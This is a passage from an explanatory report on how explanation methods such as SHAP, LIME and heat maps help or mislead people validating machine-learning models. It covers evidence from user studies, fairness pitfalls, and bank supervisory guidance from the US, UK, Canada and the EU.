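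The map also did not show the most useful fact, that the model was responding to age. Clinicians would have had to infer this from highlighted bones in only three biased cases. The students who recognised the snow classifier's fault had an easier task, because they saw ten photographs together and could name the cue. Diagnosis was also difficult without the model, so clinicians who doubted a prediction may not have had a better answer.

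### How far the results apply to validators

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by the decision it is meant to support. For debugging, it measures success by how well the repaired model performs on test data. Jabbour and colleagues measured how often clinicians made the correct diagnosis, so their results do not show how many missed the fault. Some may have found the heat map odd and still followed the prediction.

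A validator could also have run tests that the clinicians could not. Among patients without pneumonia, comparing the model's predictions for those over and under 80 would probably have exposed the bias without any heat map. Viewing several hundred heat maps side by side would have made it much harder to miss that they highlighted bones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model case by case, but weak evidence about validation. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find such models before hospitals use them.

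The studies of data scientists are more relevant because their participants were examining a model and had similar training to many validators. A validator who doesn't know what a SHAP value measures will misread the plot however much time they have. The rate of missed faults is much less certain. Only four of eleven people noticed the missing values, so the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The participants also didn't have weeks to work, colleagues to consult or responsibility for the outcome.

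Giving people more time helps only if they use it. In the 2024 experiment, the comparison group spent about 20 minutes on the questions, so the other groups could presumably have taken longer than the five minutes they spent.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Some positive results come from studies that could not detect over-trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the model's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the advice raises their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge the model.

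Other studies separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

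Explanations have helped people find faults when the clue was easy to name. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people detect bias when a model used a protected feature directly, but not when it used a proxy for that feature. Telling people about the bias or the proxy helped them detect proxy bias. In a small study of hate-speech detectors, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that some attributions helped people recognise biased models. People did better when the attributions showed only how much each word mattered, and not which way it pushed the prediction. This result may not apply to images, because pixels are harder to interpret than words.

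In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) showed 40 people pairs of heat maps, one from a fair face-recognition model and one from a biased model. The biased models had learned from data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. In one comparison, people chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. In the other, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). The statistical test assumes that all choices were independent, but each person made many, so the preference for the biased model is less certain than the p-value suggests.

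People also did better when they could test their own ideas. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked participants to find faults in agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. Some watched preselected videos, while others used a tool called ASQ-IT to request clips of particular situations. The ASQ-IT users were more successful. Six of them revised their first idea of the fault, and four of those six improved their score. Dashboard users did poorly in the 2024 experiment, but they were answering general questions about a model, whereas the ASQ-IT users were looking for a fault and could check a specific suspicion. Validation is more like looking for a fault, although the ASQ-IT study was small and did not involve tables or photographs.

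### Mistaking an attribution for a cause

One respondent in Kaur and colleagues' survey approved of the income model because it predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. SHAP showed only how the model had used marital status. The respondent supplied the inheritance explanation, which made a pattern that needed checking seem like an established fact.

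Some attributions make it easier to see the mistake of treating a predictor as a cause. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Nobody would conclude that hospitals should keep priests away. The attribution is still useful to a validator, because it shows that the predictions could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changes. Predictions that rely on blood pressure or income could go wrong in the same way, but readers are less likely to consider this because a causal explanation comes to mind so easily.

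### Mistaking a ranking for a verdict on fairness

The same respondent looked at the top features and concluded that ethnicity and gender did not affect the model much. A ranking can't support that conclusion. Suppose a credit model adds 20 points of risk for members of a minority that makes up 2% of applicants. Marginal SHAP assigns group membership 19.6 points for each member and −0.4 for everyone else, so its average absolute value is only 0.8 points. Any feature that typically moves predictions by 5 points would rank far above it. If the model used postcode as a proxy instead, the SHAP value for group membership would be zero.

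*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers altered the SHAP calculation for a model that predicted reoffending. Race then appeared less important, but the model discriminated as before. The paper also cites evidence from healthcare that SHAP and LIME explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients, so checks based on these explanations may be least reliable for the people they should protect.

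Explanations can also make a model seem fair without mentioning the inputs it uses. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone would pass. They showed 83 crowd workers eight of its predictions with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail.

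People who saw the most detail, including charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated its racial fairness 3.9 with the least detail and 4.8 with more. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed this, so the experiment did not test SHAP. The results are a reason for validators to choose which explanations they see instead of accepting a developer's selection.

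A direct check of fairness compares approval rates and errors between groups. Even a clear difference needs interpretation. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that it may come from the system or reflect existing inequality in society, and the two call for different remedies.

### Mistaking a plausible picture for proof

*Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a review, warns that convincing but incorrect explanations can make clinicians rely too much on a model. Even a heat map that highlights the lungs does not show which cue the model used there.

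*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an explanation is useful for debugging only if some result could prove it wrong. It cites an earlier criticism that heat maps are often used as descriptive aids instead of testable claims. The claim that a model relies on the lungs becomes testable if the validator adds that covering the bones should barely change the prediction. Jabbour's age-based model would probably have failed that test.

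Validators can do the same with tabular data by writing down what they expect before they see the plot. A data scientist who had predicted that income would change gradually with age would have had to treat the spike at 38 as a failed prediction and find out why the data contained so many 38-year-olds.

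## What bank supervisors require of explanations

Bank supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks, may ask to see a bank's validation work. They expect banks to understand their models but seldom specify which explanations to produce. The newest US guidance is less specific than some of the material it replaced.

### The US guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance on 17 April 2026. Under it, validators evaluate whether a model performs as expected, look for errors and limitations, and clarify which uses are appropriate. The amount of work varies with what the model is for and how much business depends on it. A model that scores every credit card applicant therefore deserves more scrutiny than one that covers a small portfolio.

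The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" only once, and it does not define them, name a method or set a standard for a good explanation. It offers comparison with other models as an alternative, so a bank could apparently follow the guidance without producing any of the kinds of explanation described here.

Earlier US material was more explicit. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC's 2021 handbook booklet on model risk defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's processes and outcomes. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the booklet required someone to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, withdrew the booklet and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

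The new guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. A missing SHAP plot would not in itself violate the law, but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks that use many complex models. It excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are new and changing quickly. It covers other machine-learning models, such as boosted-tree credit models.

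In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative and agentic systems. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when rating the risk of a use. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

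Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. US lenders must already give rejected applicants the principal reasons, and the framework does not change that. Independent audits would go further, because a lender can give four reasons for every rejection without anyone checking that they match the model.

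### The proposal to accept less explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity rather than for the Bank for International Settlements, list five limitations of explanation methods:

- Inaccuracy: an explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.
- Instability: a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- Failure to generalise: an explanation may not hold for a broader population.
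- No ground truth: there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- Misleading plausibility: a wrong explanation can look convincing.

Instability is not always a defect, so a supervisor who penalised every unstable explanation would also penalise faithful explanations of jagged models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still recommend that banks use explanation methods for black-box models in critical decisions, preferably several together. Developers could first be required to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. Supervisors could then allow some models that fall short of the explainability standard, provided the shortfall is limited and the model is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.

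Such a model would need safeguards. The bank might often test whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, sometimes with outside testers, and monitor the outputs while the model is in use. The model might also need closer human oversight, automatic cut-offs for extreme situations and a plan for quickly taking it out of use. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the types of lending covered or set a stricter minimum for the result.

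The main weakness of this proposal is that a shortcut can help a model qualify for the exception. The skin-lesion network that relied on surgical ink would have outperformed a model that did not rely on it on held-out images. It would also have passed a repeatability test, because the same ink produces the same output every time. The requirement to test in varied scenarios could expose the shortcut, but only if one of them removes the ink. Supervisors who adopt the proposal should ask for evidence of better performance on later or outside data, and for direct tests of suspected shortcuts.

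### Insurance, the UK and Canada

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors went further towards naming methods in a July 2025 paper. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the paper suggests that insurers could deploy complex AI systems provided they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limits. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model. They could also use complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones.

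Running SHAP or LIME is easy, so meeting such a condition proves little unless someone checks the results. The association's example of an explanation for customers attributes 40% of the impact on a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. These percentages do not show whether each factor raised or lowered the premium. In the faulty loan model, an applicant with missed payments and high debt has marginal SHAP values of 29 and −11 points. As shares of the total impact, these values would become nearly three-quarters and just over a quarter, without the minus sign that is the clue to the fault.

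The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in May 2023. It describes explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Banks have to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. Under the principles, poor explainability is a source of complexity, which can raise the model's risk rating and so lead to more demanding checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that rules of this type require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

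Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers explainability in more detail in its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated financial institutions of any size, including insurers, although smaller and simpler institutions can do less. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline covers all types of models and prohibits none. The guideline therefore includes generative AI, unlike the US guidance.

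OSFI added guidance on explainability after institutions asked for it during the consultation. Explainability now comes up at several stages:

1. Before development, the model's owner considers how much explanation the use requires and whether a black box needs other controls.
2. During development, the institution sets explainability requirements that reflect the model's purpose, its autonomy and its possible effects on customers.
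3. During review, someone independent of the developers evaluates whether the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use.
4. At deployment, the institution reviews the requirements again and passes the explanations to the people who need them.

An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if the institution has compensating controls or justifies using it. The guideline does not define "explainable enough", so two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same model.

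### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to design such systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, information that helps users interpret or explain its output. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use counts as the provider. Article 13 does not prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method.

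Unlike the US guidance, the Act is binding law, but these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, entered into force six days before that deadline. The new date for credit assessment and similar uses is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

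### What a validation file would contain

Suppose a bank wants to use boosted trees to decide credit card applications. None of these texts specifies everything the bank's file on the model should contain, but together they suggest questions the file should cover.

The file would begin with the model's purpose, its approved uses, its risk rating and the level of explanation needed. The validator should add the expected direction of each important feature before seeing any plots. The rest of the file would combine explanations with other tests:

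| Question | Useful explanation | Other test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use its features sensibly? | Individual conditional expectation curves and signed marginal SHAP values | Comparison with a readable model, and stress tests |
| Are its predictions correct? | None | Predicted and actual defaults in later records, overall and by group |
| Why did it reject this applicant? | Signed marginal SHAP values, compared with approved applicants | Changing the named features and rerunning the model |
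| Does it treat groups fairly? | Conditional SHAP, to look for stand-ins for a protected feature | Approval and error rates for each group |
| Does it still work? | SHAP values of the loss over time | Error over time and checks of the incoming data |

LIME is a poor choice for this file if the model has hundreds of features, because it did badly on such models in the lending study. Prototypes and criticisms can give a credit officer a few real applicants to examine, but they do not show how the model uses each feature.

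The faulty loan model shows how the two kinds of evidence work together. Among 1,000 held-out applicants, it predicts about 320 defaults, and about 300 occur. Even if the model were right, the number of defaults would vary by about 25 in either direction, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. A validator who compared only the totals would probably approve the model.

The negative SHAP value for high debt gives the validator a reason to look separately at the 50 applicants with missed payments and low debt. The model predicts 45 defaults among them, but only about 25 occur. If the predictions were right, the number would almost always be between 40 and 49, so the comparison with actual defaults shows that the predictions for this group are too high.

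### What to record about each explanation

OSFI's guideline requires an inventory that includes each significant model's version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and latest review. It does not mention the settings behind an explanation, and neither does the US guidance. Someone who wanted to reproduce the explanations would also need these records:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, and the output explained | A feature can affect the score without affecting the decision |
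| Method, software version and settings | "SHAP" can mean marginal or conditional values, and LIME depends on its kernel width |
| Baseline data, and the reason for choosing them | In the faulty loan model, missed payments get anything from 0 to 58 points depending on the baseline |
| Number of reruns, and the range of values and ranks | A single run can hide a tie between features |
| Number of retrained models, if any | An average over several models may not describe the one in use |
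| Feature groups, and the values inside each group | A group can hide reliance on an unacceptable feature |
| Number of real applicants affected | A strange effect may apply only to combinations that nobody has |

Grouping matters most when features are correlated. Correlation made rankings unreliable in the Bank of England staff simulation. The file should also keep the individual values, because a later reviewer may disagree with the groups.

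An entry for the faulty model could be short. It might state that, for applicants with both problems, high debt has an exact marginal SHAP value of about −11 points in version 1, with all 1,000 held-out applicants as the baseline. The calculation involves no sampling, so no rerun is necessary. The entry would then give the predicted and actual defaults for the 50 affected applicants and recommend correcting the model before use. The US guidance mentions documentation as a way to track recommendations and responses, so the file should also record how the developers responded to the recommendation.

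### Models from outside suppliers

A supplier may refuse to reveal a model's code or training data. The US guidance recognizes this, but its principles still apply to such models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, its standards say a bank must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. They also cite a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

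Post-hoc methods can help here because most of them need only the model's outputs. A bank that can send test cases to the supplier's model can draw its own partial dependence plots and calculate its own SHAP values. It should do so even if the supplier provides explanations, because an interested party can make them misleading. But the validator still needs information about the training data to judge whether a pattern comes from real borrowers or from an error in the records.

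### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation reproduced every output of a black box, the organisation could use the explanation as its model. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs, so validators have to check both the model and the explanation.

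This argument applies most directly to LIME, which approximates the black box with another model. A SHAP value isn't meant to predict the model's other outputs, so its problem is usually missing information. A readable model has the same practical advantage over both, because the validator can inspect the calculation itself and often correct one part of it, as in the pneumonia project.

Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. The pneumonia data support this, since the readable models slightly outperformed the black boxes they were compared with. In the lending study, the logistic regression also beat the neural network that used the same 44 features. The boosted trees did better than both, but they used 652 features. None of the study's four main models was a readable one with all 652 features, so the study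 cannot show how much of the gain came from the black box and how much from the extra information.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reply that complex models sometimes do perform better, and that a ban could stop banks from managing risk well or serving customers better. They acknowledge that Canada's supervisor and a research partner have questioned whether complex models are always more accurate. They also cite a claim that people can follow only about seven rules at once. People can read an additive model with 652 curves only one curve at a time, and they can misread those curves. In the experiment with the false 38-year-olds, people with plots of a readable model did only slightly better than people with SHAP plots.

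The two positions are similar. Rudin's proposed rule would forbid a black box only where a readable model performs equally well, and a milder version would require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' first step also requires a comparison with simpler models. Under either approach, a bank has to build a good readable model, with the same data and as much care as the black box, before it can claim to need the black box.

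The readable model is useful for validation even if the bank never uses it. With enough data, a logistic regression trained on the fictional loan applicants would closely match the plain model and give debt a weight near zero. The validator could then list the applicants for whom the regression's predictions differ most from the faulty model's. Everyone at the top of the list would have low debt and missed payments.
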